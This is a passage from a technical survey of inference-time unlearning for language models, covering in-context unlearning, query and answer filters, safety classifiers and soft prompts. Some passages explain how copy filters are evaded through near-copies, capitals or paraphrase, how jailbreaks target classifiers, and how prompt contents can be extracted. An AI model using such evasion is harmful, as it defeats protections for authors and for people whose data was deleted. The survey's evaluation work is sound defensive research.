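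Estimating the two distributions takes shadow models, which are extra models that the tester trains only for comparison. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten for each setting on different random subsets of the data, so that any given forget set was in the training data of five and missing from the other five. They applied the unlearning method to the first group and left the second alone. For each model they recorded a confidence score,

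$$\phi=\log p_y-\log\sum_{y'\neq y}p_{y'},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true label and the sum covers every other token in the vocabulary. A probability of 0.95 gives a score of about 2.9 and 0.99 gives about 4.6. They then fitted a bell curve to the scores in each group.

Suppose the retrained models' scores on one review center on 3.0 and the unlearned models' scores on 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that scores 4.0 has a likelihood ratio of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5 to 1 in favor of having trained on the review. A cutoff of about 4.16 wrongly flags 1% of the retrained models and correctly flags about 9% of the unlearned models, so the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is 0.09. Perfect unlearning would give 0.01, because the two score distributions would coincide and the test would flag both groups equally often.

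Pawelczyk and colleagues report the rate at this strict setting because average performance can hide serious leaks. An attacker who can identify a few people in the training data with near certainty may do more harm than one who guesses slightly better than chance about everyone.

### Results

They fine-tuned models on 25,000 examples from each of four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), Amazon product reviews, AG News (articles in four categories) and SQuAD (question answering). The models were Llama-2-7B and four sizes of the openly available Bloom model, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The forget sets had 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples.

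The main comparison used the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model and tested in-context unlearning against gradient ascent, a weight-level method that raises the model's loss on the forget set by running training in reverse. In-context unlearning had the lower true-positive rate in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and forget-set size, and its rate stayed close to 0.01. With 5 or 10 deletions, however, gradient ascent did worse than leaving the model alone, so beating it there is weak evidence that in-context unlearning works. The paper also reports each method's best result from several settings, three values of $L$ for in-context unlearning and four learning rates for gradient ascent. An operator who had to fix $L$ in advance might get worse results.

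Gradient ascent was more accurate than in-context unlearning on new test examples when the forget set was small. The gap narrowed at 10 deletions, and at 20 gradient ascent lost a lot of accuracy while in-context unlearning's accuracy remained stable. On Amazon reviews, accuracy stayed within 1% of the untreated model's.

In-context unlearning worked better on larger models. With 10 deletions on SST-2, it improved on the untreated model's true-positive rate by 42% for the smallest Bloom model and 54% for the largest. Llama-2-7B's true-positive rate also came close to 0.01 with 1, 10 and 20 deletions.

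The results on SQuAD were weaker, as this table shows.

| Deletions | True-positive rate, untreated | True-positive rate, in-context unlearning | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, in-context unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0241 | 0.0183 | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| 10 | 0.0247 | 0.0140 | 72.2% | 60.3% |

With 10 deletions, the method removed about 73% of the excess over 0.01, but accuracy fell by 12 points. A model retrained without 10 of its 25,000 examples would be almost exactly as accurate as the original, so the method did not match the retrained model. LiRA-Forget cannot detect this failure because it measures losses only on the forget set.

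Pawelczyk and colleagues also changed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered, using Bloom 1.1B on SST-2 with one deletion. The model was easier to distinguish from a retrained one when the deleted example kept its correct label than when the label was flipped. It was also easier to distinguish when a random training example with a wrong label replaced the deleted example, at least at false positive rates of 1% or below. Both the deleted example and the wrong label seem to be necessary.

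The number of correct examples also mattered. The test's area under the curve is the chance that it ranks a random unlearned model above a random retrained one, so 0.5 means guessing. It was 0.67 with $L=2$ and 0.58 for the untreated model, so the prompt made the deletion easier to detect than doing nothing. Results were best with 4 or 6 correct examples.

The 0.58 also means there was little to remove. On SQuAD, the test caught about 25 of every 1,000 cases where the model had trained on the examples, and gave 10 false alarms for every 1,000 cases where it had not. Pawelczyk and colleagues accept that doing nothing is a reasonable strategy if a test cannot tell training examples from others before unlearning. Their baseline was only slightly above that point. The figures also average over ordinary examples, so they give little idea of how the method would handle an unusual record that a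 model had memorized word for word.

The test may also be too weak to detect existing leakage. It estimates each group's bell curve from only five shadow models, and a standard deviation computed from five values is typically off by about a third. Such errors matter most far from the mean, and a 1% cutoff lies more than two standard deviations away. A badly calibrated test catches fewer cases, so a rate near 0.01 could come from thorough forgetting or from a poor test. More shadow models would help, but the main comparison already took about 1,800 GPU-hours with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. An operator who rents a model may be unable to run the test, since it requires fine-tuning many copies.

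### Why a wrong label can outweigh training

A wrong label in the prompt could change the model's answer in two ways. The model might infer a rule, for example that "Positive" and "Negative" have swapped meanings here. Or it might find the line in the prompt that matches the query and repeat the label next to it. Most research on flipped labels is about inferring the rule, which models often fail to do.

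*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models on 26 datasets, giving them 16 examples with random labels. The models scored only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels. In three of the four settings where every label was wrong, the examples still provided at least 92% of the benefit of correct ones. The paper concludes that examples mainly show a model the format, the kind of text and the possible answers, while the link between text and label comes from pretraining. There were exceptions, such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

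Larger models are generally more likely to follow changed labels. Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped every label in prompts with 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. The original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions did not fall below chance. This matters for in-context unlearning because most models that companies offer to the public are instruction-tuned. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same effect of size with 16 examples, in chat models as well as base models.

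Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to restore the lost ability. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned PaLM models on prompts whose labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the task from the examples. This raised accuracy on flipped-label tasks by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34 points for the largest, but average performance was still not significantly better than random guessing. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it doesn't suit an operator who cannot or does not want to change them.

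More recent models of modest size still resist changed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and reports that they overrode their training at a rate of zero. This rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do.

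The accuracy figures in the appendix are more informative. On SST-2 with eight flipped examples, the models still gave the true label on between 37% and 82% of reviews, depending on the model. A model that fully adopted the flipped labels would give the true label on about 10% or fewer. With one flipped example the range was 76% to 92%, so eight examples had more effect than one, but not enough to reverse the task. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label on 37% of reviews and the instruction-tuned version on 47%, which fits the PaLM results.

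The results in Wang, Tse and Zhu's *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) are compatible with Krishna Kumar's, although they seem to show the opposite. Wang, Tse and Zhu flipped the labels consistently in both the examples and the test questions, and all seven of their models, each with around 1 billion parameters, improved as they saw more examples. But they measured improvement over the same model with no examples. A model that is right 80% of the time starts at about 20% when the scoring is flipped. If examples raise it to 45%, it has learned something from them but still follows its training more often than the prompt. They also used up to 32 examples, four times as many as Krishna Kumar.

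Other work also finds that examples do not easily override a model's training. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made performance significantly worse, even at the largest number of examples tested for each model and task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a puzzle that asks whether a list of steps leads back to the start. When "Yes" and "No" were swapped, the model did badly with examples alone and much better with fine-tuning.

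In-context unlearning probably works on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, despite models' reluctance to follow flipped labels, because it relies on matching a single line, which is easier for a model than learning a new rule. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) call this the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. They put an exact copy of the test review in the prompt with a wrong label, and GPT-J gave that label 73.9% of the time. The larger GPT-NeoX did so 81.7% of the time. When the copy had the correct label, the models gave it 90.8% and 94.2% of the time, respectively. Earlier work that they cite had found a possible mechanism. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that decide which earlier tokens influence the next one, look for earlier text that resembles the current token and copy what came after it.

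Copying would explain why a random example with a wrong label worked less well than the deleted example itself, and why too few correct examples led to overcorrection. But the evidence is indirect. Lyu and colleagues measured copying by checking which label made the review's text most probable, while Pawelczyk and colleagues had their models predict the label directly, so the copying rates may not carry over. In-context unlearning also needs only a small shift in the model's confidence, which is a smaller change than copying the label.

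A method that relies on the model copying labels from its prompt also affects similar examples. When Lyu and colleagues filled the prompt with the sentences most similar to the test review and gave them random labels, GPT-J's accuracy on a set of customer reviews was 62.1%, compared with 73.2% with no examples. A guest's review that closely resembles a deleted one might therefore get the wrong label. The method might also work less well on a rewording of the deleted review, which would match the prompt less closely. LiRA-Forget, as Pawelczyk and colleagues ran it, would not show this because it uses only the original wording.

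### What the prompt costs and what it keeps

Gradient ascent changes the model once and adds no computation to later queries. In-context unlearning needs much less memory, but its longer prompt adds computation to every query. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured both methods with Llama-2-7B on SST-2.

| Deletions | Memory, gradient ascent | Memory, in-context unlearning | Time per run, gradient ascent | Time per run, in-context unlearning |
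|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 GB | 29.9 GB | 0.40 s | 0.42 s |
| 5 | 64.8 GB | 30.6 GB | 0.40 s | 0.57 s |
| 10 | 68.9 GB | 31.9 GB | 0.40 s | 0.99 s |
| 20 | 68.9 GB | 34.2 GB | 0.40 s | 1.64 s |

Pawelczyk and colleagues could run the method on a 32 GB graphics card because it uses less memory, while gradient ascent needed an 80 GB card. But with 20 deletions, each run took four times as long. Deletion requests also accumulate, because each person's data has to stay in the prompt when later requests arrive. At the average rate in the table, each further example adds about 0.06 seconds to a run, so a thousand would add about a minute, if they fit in the prompt. They call larger requests infeasible with the current design. An operator could include only the deleted examples that resemble the query, but would have to search the forget set before each answer.

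It is also unclear how to apply the method to free text, because a paragraph of a novel or a biography has no obvious opposite the way a sentiment label does. Of the datasets, SQuAD is the closest to free text, and accuracy suffered most there. Pawelczyk and colleagues left open-ended generation as an open problem in 2024. Min and colleagues had met a similar difficulty with random labels, since a useful wrong answer has to be wrong for its question but still look like a typical answer. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), which works on weight-level unlearning, objects more generally that such prompts are often designed for one scenario and may not generalize to others.

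The method also requires the operator to keep the data that someone asked it to delete. Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate it with a table of people in which Alice's record contains her name, net worth and zip code. To make the model forget Alice, the operator puts all three into the prompt and changes only her label, from positive to neutral. The operator has to keep her record for as long as the model is in use and send it with unrelated users' queries. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the record each time. A logit offset can avoid this, because the operator no longer needs the examples once it has the smaller models that compute the offset.

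The prompt can also leak the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can reconstruct parts of a prompt from a model's output scores and so recover personal information in its examples. After the deletion request, Alice's record appears in plain text in front of each query, whereas an attacker could previously learn about her only from faint traces in the weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this an open risk and did not test whether their method is vulnerable to it.

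## Filters on questions and answers

A filter, separate from the model, checks whether the question or the answer concerns the forgotten subject. If it finds nothing, the model replies as usual. An instruction instead relies on the model to suppress knowledge it still holds, and in-context unlearning sends the deleted records with every query.

A filter's check, or gate, can be a list of names, a small trained classifier, or another language model that receives a yes-or-no question. An input filter applies the gate to the question before the model runs. This avoids generating an answer that would be blocked, but the filter has to predict from the question alone what the model would reveal. An output filter applies the gate to the model's draft answer. It can catch a forbidden fact in reply to an innocent-looking question, but only after the model has generated the draft.

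The operator also has to choose what happens when the gate flags a question or answer. Usually the system returns a fixed refusal. The operator can instead pass the question on with an instruction to answer incorrectly, make the model rewrite its draft, or corrupt the question before the model reads it. Because of this choice, two systems with the same gate can get very different benchmark scores.

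### Four filters on TOFU

Thaker and colleagues turned to output filters on TOFU after their one-line prefix had changed nothing. They let the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answer, then withheld the answer if it concerned one of the authors to forget. They used four kinds of gate:

- GPT-4, which received the authors' names and the question of whether the answer contained information about any of them;
- the ordinary Llama-2-7B, without TOFU fine-tuning, with the same prompt;
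- a classification head, which is a single layer trained on top of a frozen Llama-2-7B, with a new one for each forget set;
- a plain text search for the authors' names.

In the table, "forget" is the share of forget questions that the system declined to answer, and "retain" is the share of the remaining questions that it answered correctly.

| Gate | 2 authors (1%), forget | 2 authors, retain | 10 authors (5%), forget | 10 authors, retain | 20 authors (10%), forget | 20 authors, retain |
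|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.995 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.995 | 0.099 | 0.925 | 0.212 |
| Trained head | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Name search | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

Llama-2-7B performed poorly as a filter. With ten names in its prompt, it flagged nearly every forget question but also blocked about 90% of the answers about other authors. Its retain accuracy was slightly higher with twenty names, and Thaker and colleagues leave open whether the length of the list or the particular names caused the errors. Training a head on the same model fixed most of them and took only one workstation graphics card, an option that matters to operators who cannot send private text to another company. GPT-4 may have had an advantage on this test because it generated the TOFU biographies.

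Name search was perfect on the 1% set, which covers two authors, but nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, so this result reflects the benchmark more than the filter. Thaker and colleagues write that name search easily beat the other gates, but their figures support this only for the 1% set. With ten authors, it missed 6% of the forget questions, while the trained head missed 1%.

These scores count refusals, whereas a retrained model would mostly guess. Thaker and colleagues concede that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical test. With name search, they could not compute the truth ratio, which divides by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer. Those answers usually contain the author's name, so the filter gives them a probability of zero.

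*GUARD* tested a hypothetical output filter that perfectly detects forbidden answers and replaces each one with "I'm not sure". On the 1% set with Llama-2-7B, the filter's forget quality was 0.0002, far below the 0.05 threshold. The retrained model's guesses reproduced about 41% of the words in the correct answers, while the filter's replies reproduced none. Better detection therefore cannot raise the score of a filter with a fixed reply.

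### Multiple-choice questions need an input filter

The model answers WMDP questions with a single letter, so an output filter cannot detect from "C" alone whether the question was about a pathogen. Thaker and colleagues therefore filtered the questions instead, again using Llama-2-7B as the filter.

Their basic test was "Would the following be appropriate for a general college biology or computer science exam?" If the gate answered no, the system told the main model to give a random incorrect answer. Used alone, this test would also reject a question about the French Revolution, which doesn't belong in a biology or computer science exam. So they added an earlier question, which asked whether the text contains topics such as biology and computer science. The system then called for an incorrect answer only if the gate answered yes to the topic question and no to the exam question.

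| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | Full MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| One-line instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
| Two-step input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 6.48 |
| RMU (weight-level) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

The first four columns are percentages of correct answers, and MT-Bench scores the quality of conversation out of ten. The filter suppressed slightly more than the instruction and did much less damage to general knowledge. With the filter, the model scored 66.7% on college biology (68.1% untreated), 48.2% on virology (52.4% untreated), and 64% on computer security (65% untreated). Its accuracy on college computer science rose from 50% to 54%, which is probably noise. The filter reduced conversation quality the most of the three methods, which suggests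 that the gate sometimes fired on ordinary requests.

The filter left a lot of hazardous knowledge in place. It suppressed about 31% of the biology answers the model knew, by the same simple calculation that gave 29% for the one-line instruction. Newer models do not make the two prompts much better. When *ICCU* reran them in 2026 and counted how often the gate fired, Qwen3-14B flagged 47% of the biology questions and 28.4% of MMLU, while Llama-3-8B flagged 39.5% and 14.5%. Asking whether something suits a college exam is a loose test of whether it is dangerous.

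### When forbidden questions are rare

Forbidden questions make up a much higher share of benchmarks than of ordinary traffic, which makes gates look better than they are in use. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, 1,000 of them on the forbidden topic, and its gate catches 97% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. The gate would block about 970 forbidden queries and about 100,000 harmless ones each day, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked queries would be about the forbidden topic.

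In general, if a share $\pi$ of queries is in scope, the gate catches a share $t$ of those and blocks a share $f$ of the rest, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

For half the blocks to be correct in this example, $f$ would have to be about 0.0097%, or roughly one harmless query in 10,000. Raising $t$ from 97% to 100% would hardly help, because it would stop only 30 more forbidden queries a day and there would still be 100,000 wrong blocks.

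The harm from wrongly blocking a question depends on how the system replies. A refusal annoys people, but they know the system has blocked their question. Thaker and colleagues' WMDP filter deliberately gives wrong answers, which would leave 100,000 people a day with false information and no sign that the filter had blocked them.

### Classifiers around a large hosted model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for filters at this scale. The filters are meant to stop people, including those using jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic does not present the work as unlearning, but the design is the same in that the guarded model's weights keep the knowledge and classifiers control what reaches the user.

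Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. They use a language model to generate questions and answers for each category, then paraphrase them, translate them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. They fine-tune smaller language models on this material. When a new kind of danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

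An input classifier checks the whole prompt. An output classifier runs as the model writes the answer, because users of a chat service see the text appear word by word. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. The filter also depends on correct deployment. During an early test, a deployment error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

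In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces both compute and wrongful refusals. An exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question that prompted it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Running it on all traffic took about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so a classifier about a third of the size screens all traffic first and sends anything suspicious to the exchange classifier. The smaller classifier never refuses a request itself, so it can tolerate many false alarms.

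About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per check and the small one, which checks every query, uses 1/3, then each query uses about 0.43 units on average (1/3 + 0.1), 77% of it in the small classifier. Together with faster software and newer models, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already computes while writing. A probe adds almost no compute, but only an operator with access to the model's internals can use one. The researchers average its score over several neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, and it flagged 0.05%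 of production traffic. Combining the published ratios gives a compute overhead of about 1%, but this is a rough estimate because the guarded models differ.

At 10 million queries a day, 0.38% means 38,000 mistaken blocks and 0.05% means 5,000. If both systems caught the same 970 forbidden queries as in the earlier example, about 2.5% of the older system's blocks would be correct, compared with about 16% of the newer one's. The catch rates are harder to compare because the 95% comes from automated attacks, while Cunningham and colleagues rely mostly on people paid to break the system. Those people found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Two cases are too few for a precise rate.

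### Blocking copied text

Copyright needs a different kind of filter, because the operator may allow the model to discuss a book but not to reproduce it. The simplest defense blocks any n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, that appears in the protected text. The operator stores every n-gram of that text, and before the model adds a token, the system checks whether the last $n$ tokens, including the new one, would match a stored n-gram. If they would, it picks another token. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally flags one that isn't stored, makes this check fast even for a very large collection.

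Ippolito and colleagues studied this defense in 2022 and argued in their title that preventing verbatim memorization "gives a false sense of privacy". The defense stops little besides exact copies. With $n=10$, a passage that changes every tenth word never contains ten matching words in a row, so it passes the check with 90% of the original intact. A model can produce such near-copies even when the user has no ill intent. When the filter forbids the next word, the model outputs a close alternative and may then return to the memorized passage. A user can also ask for the text in capital letters, which changes the tokens but not the content. Paraphrases get through the filter for the same reason, as do memorized facts about a person, which can be worded in any way.

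CoTaEval, a 2024 benchmark of copyright takedown methods, compared this kind of blocking with system prompts and weight-level unlearning on news articles and books. It measured how closely the output resembled the protected text, whether the model still knew the facts in that text, whether it kept its general abilities, and how fast it ran. It scored factual knowledge separately because copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts. No method did well on every measure.

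A perfect filter can also make a model's output less like that of a model that never saw the text. GUARD fine-tuned two models on the first Harry Potter book, then measured the gap between each treated model's overlap with the book and the same model's overlap before fine-tuning. On OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta, the perfect output filter widened the gap from 1.53 to 2.98. On Llama-2-7B, it narrowed the gap from 3.66 to 0.53. A model that has never seen a passage still produces some of the same words when it continues the text, while the filter's reply, "I'm not sure", contains none of them. This would hardly matter to a publisher, whose goal is to prevent copying.

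### Blocking words while the model writes

GUARD's own method is designed to avoid the fixed reply. Suppose Carmen Montenegro is on the list of authors to forget, and a user asks what she writes.

1. A small neural network reads the average of the question's internal representations and decides whether it falls within the forget set.
2. If it does, the system searches the stored forget set for the most similar item and retrieves its answer.
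3. A language model extracts the key phrases from that answer, in this case "historical fiction".
4. The main model writes its reply while keeping several candidate versions in play. The system throws out any version that begins to match a forbidden phrase, or whose latest word is too close to one in meaning according to a sentence-similarity model.

The model has to continue with its next-ranked choice, perhaps "romance", which is much closer to what a model that never learned the answer would guess. On the 1% set with Llama-2-7B, forget quality was 0.165, compared with 0.0002 for the perfect filter. The replies shared 39% of their words with the correct answers, compared with 41% for the retrained model.

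GUARD's check on meaning mattered more than its exact matching. Forget quality was 0.003 with exact matching alone and 0.054 without exact matching. That fits the trouble with n-grams, although the 1% set has only 40 questions. Forget quality is also insensitive in this test. When GUARD blocked every word of the stored answer instead of the key phrases, the score stayed at 0.165, even though the replies then shared under 2% of their words with the correct ones.

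GUARD reports no loss of model utility. Its gate made no errors on the benchmark's original questions, so the untouched model answered every retain question, but the gate had been trained on those same questions. On reworded forget questions it missed between 0.15% and 2.6%, depending on the forget set, and it wrongly flagged up to 0.33% of general questions from four other benchmarks. In the example of 10 million queries a day, a rate of 0.33% would mean 33,000 wrongly flagged queries.

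Retrieval can also fail. For reworded questions, a plain similarity search found the right stored answer 91% to 95% of the time. Adding a reranking model raised this to between 96% and 97% and took about 5.5 milliseconds longer. When the search fetches the wrong answer, the system blocks the wrong phrases, and the answer it should have blocked can get through. The operator also has to store the answers it wants the model to forget. In-context unlearning has the same problem, but here the answers do not go into the prompt.

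The operator of a system that already looks up documents can add a similar filter to the document store. For each subject to be suppressed, the operator adds an entry telling the model to keep that subject confidential, and the search retrieves the entry when a question matches it. Suppression then depends on how well the search matches questions to entries and how well the model obeys the instruction.

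### Rewriting until a checker accepts

Other designs let the model write a full answer and then have another component judge it. The four-agent pipeline that Qiu and colleagues describe works this way and needs several model calls for every query.

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a loop with a statistical guarantee. The model answers a question under an instruction to reveal nothing about a topic such as J. K. Rowling. A stronger language model, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 10, with higher scores for revealing less, and explains its score. The system accepts an answer that scores at least 9. Otherwise the model tries again, given its earlier attempts and the verifier's reasons.

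The loop might never end on some questions, so it needs a limit on attempts. The researchers run it without a limit on $m$ sample questions and count the attempts each needs, $T_1,\dots,T_m$. For a target success rate of $1-\alpha$, the limit $T_\alpha$ is the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest count. With 99 sample questions and a 90% target, that is the 90th smallest. If new questions come from the same source as the samples, a new question's count is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among the sorted counts, so the loop finishes within the limit at least 90% of the time. This is the reasoning behind conformal prediction, and it requires no other assumptions about the model or the data.

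The guarantee is that

$$\Pr[V(y;x)\ge\lambda]\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score for answer $y$ to question $x$ and $\lambda$ is the passing mark. It covers the verifier's opinion, which may be wrong. If the verifier errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of answers, the bound drops to $(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon)$, so a 90% target with a 10% error rate guarantees only 81%. It is also an average over questions and over random choices of sample, and it makes no promise about a particular question or a user who picks unusual ones.

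The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Pro as the verifier. Across 14 combinations of model and test set with a 90% target, the share of accepted answers ranged from 80.7% to 96.4% and fell below 90% in seven. The guarantee holds only on average, so individual results can fall short. The lowest figure came from the chemistry questions, the smallest part of WMDP, with a sample of only about 40. The models needed between 3 and 20 attempts on average, and the maximum allowed was between 13 and 100. Each attempt requires a new answer and another call to the verifier, which is probably far larger than the model it checks.

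One of the paper's examples shows that the verifier can be too lenient. Asked when the first Harry Potter book came out, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the date, then the year, and after 21 attempts gave a final answer that placed the start of a popular fantasy series for young readers in the late 1990s. That answer is vaguer but true, and it still reveals part of what the model should hide.

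The verifier's prompt also contains the correct answer to the question. A benchmark supplies that answer, but an operator would have to find one for every question a user might ask. On the tests about people, Gemini 3 Pro both guided the answers and graded the final versions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report up to 93% fewer unlearning errors. Their abstract gives this reduction relative to the best existing methods, but their conclusion gives it relative to the untreated model.

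Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, replace the verifier with a second copy of the model that has gone through weight-level unlearning. The original model drafts an answer, and the system computes how much higher each token's log-probability is under the original than under the unlearned copy. If the average gap is large, the draft probably depends on forgotten material and the system rejects it. For ordinary questions the gap is small, so the first draft nearly always passes.

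For forget questions, simple redrawing would be slow because the original model would keep repeating the same memorized answer. If only one draft in 50 were acceptable, the system would need 50 drafts on average. So after each rejection, the system bans the rejected draft's content words from the next draft. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TOFU, the average scores for forgetting and for retention across eleven unlearning methods rose from about 0.75 to about 0.90. The operator has to carry out unlearning and also keep and run the original model, which still holds everything.

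### When requests accumulate

All of these systems get harder to run as the list of things to forget grows. Thaker and colleagues expected guardrails to become slower and less accurate with more deletions, and their Llama-2-7B filter already failed at ten names. A single prompt listing thousands of names would be worse.

ICCU turns each deletion request into a few short rules. It groups the request's examples by meaning, and a language model writes a one-sentence rule describing each group, based on a sample of its examples. One such rule covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents". The system stores each rule with its group's centroid, the average position of the group's examples in the embedding space, and then deletes the examples. A new request only adds rules, and an operator can reverse a request by deleting its rules. A rule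 for a private person would presumably still have to describe that person well enough for the system to recognize questions about her.

When a query arrives, the system measures its distance from the nearest centroid. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model checks whether any of the three nearest rules applies to the query. Ablation results for Llama-3-8B show why the system uses both checks.

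| Version | WMDP biology refused | MMLU refused | Time per MMLU question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance check only | 98.8% | 5.0% | 41 ms |
| Rule check only | 97.8% | 27.4% | 139 ms |
| Both | 96.8% | 3.1% | 45 ms |

The distance check keeps most questions away from the slower language model, which refuses too often when it sees every question. The rule check lets through harmless questions that lie near a forbidden group. Anthropic's two-stage classifier works the same way, running a check that takes little compute on everything and a heavier one on the suspicious part. Using both checks also makes the choice of threshold matter less. With the distance check alone, the share of MMLU refused rose sharply as the threshold loosened, but with both it stayed fairly flat.

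To test the effect of accumulating requests, the ICCU researchers split 100 TOFU authors into 20 requests of five and processed them in order, ending with 400 rules in the store. The refusal rate for any earlier request changed by at most 0.02 as later ones arrived. Repeated fine-tuning did much worse in a shorter test with three successive requests, covering biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU reduced Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy from 60.6% to 26.4%, close to guessing, while the model behind the rule filter stayed at 60.6%.

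In that test, Qwen3-14B with the filter scored 27.1% on WMDP biology, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. But a refusal contains no answer letter to grade, and 27.1% is almost exactly the score you get if each refusal counts as a one-in-four guess and the model answers the remaining 4% of questions at its normal accuracy. The score therefore reflects the refusal rate and adds no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

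As the list grew, wrong refusals on the 100 authors that the system was supposed to leave alone rose from 2% after the first request to 5% after the twelfth, and stayed there. A real service would probably block a smaller share of queries wrongly, because most everyday queries are easier to tell apart from the forget set than questions about other invented authors. But it might also receive thousands of requests. The system sets the distance threshold to the largest value that any request so far has needed, so the threshold never falls, and one broad request loosens the distance check for all the others and sends more ordinary queries to the slower rule check.

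## Learned soft prompts and corrupted inputs

An operator can change the embeddings the model receives, either by putting a soft prompt in front of every question or by corrupting only the questions that a gate flags. In both cases, an optimizer tunes the change against a measured target, so the result depends less on how well a person words an instruction.

### A learned prefix for every query

Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, replaced the written instruction with a soft prompt of 10 to 50 vectors, each the same length as a token embedding. Their method, SPUL, keeps the model's weights frozen and trains only the vectors, using the loss

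$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_f+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{kl}.$$

The forget term $\mathcal{L}_f$ penalizes the model for assigning low probability to a generic label on each forget example. The label is drawn at random from words such as "neutral", "unknown" and "None" that are not real answers to the task. If the label is "neutral" and its probability on a forget review rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty falls from 2.3 to 0.1. The retain term $\mathcal{L}_r$ applies the same kind of penalty to retain examples, but with their true labels. The last term, a KL divergence, measures how much the prefix changes the model's output probabilities on retain examples. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two retain terms.

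Bhaila and colleagues built forget sets out of related examples because they assumed that one person's request would usually cover several. They used 1,425 SST-2 film reviews that mention selected people and 5,081 Yelp reviews from a few clusters of similar text. Their third dataset combines 900 WMDP biology questions to forget with 12,679 ordinary science questions to retain. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each full dataset and then trained the prefix. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after they added the prefix. The unseen examples resemble the forget or retain set but were not in the training data.

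| Dataset | Forget set | Unseen, like forget set | Retain set | Unseen, like retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.7 → 13.0 | 96.1 → 16.1 | 99.9 → 99.2 | 95.6 → 94.9 |
| Yelp | 99.5 → 55.0 | 98.8 → 60.2 | 99.3 → 89.7 | 98.4 → 89.6 |
| WMDP and science questions | 98.1 → 5.4 | 62.7 → 3.2 | 99.7 → 99.4 | 91.8 → 89.7 |

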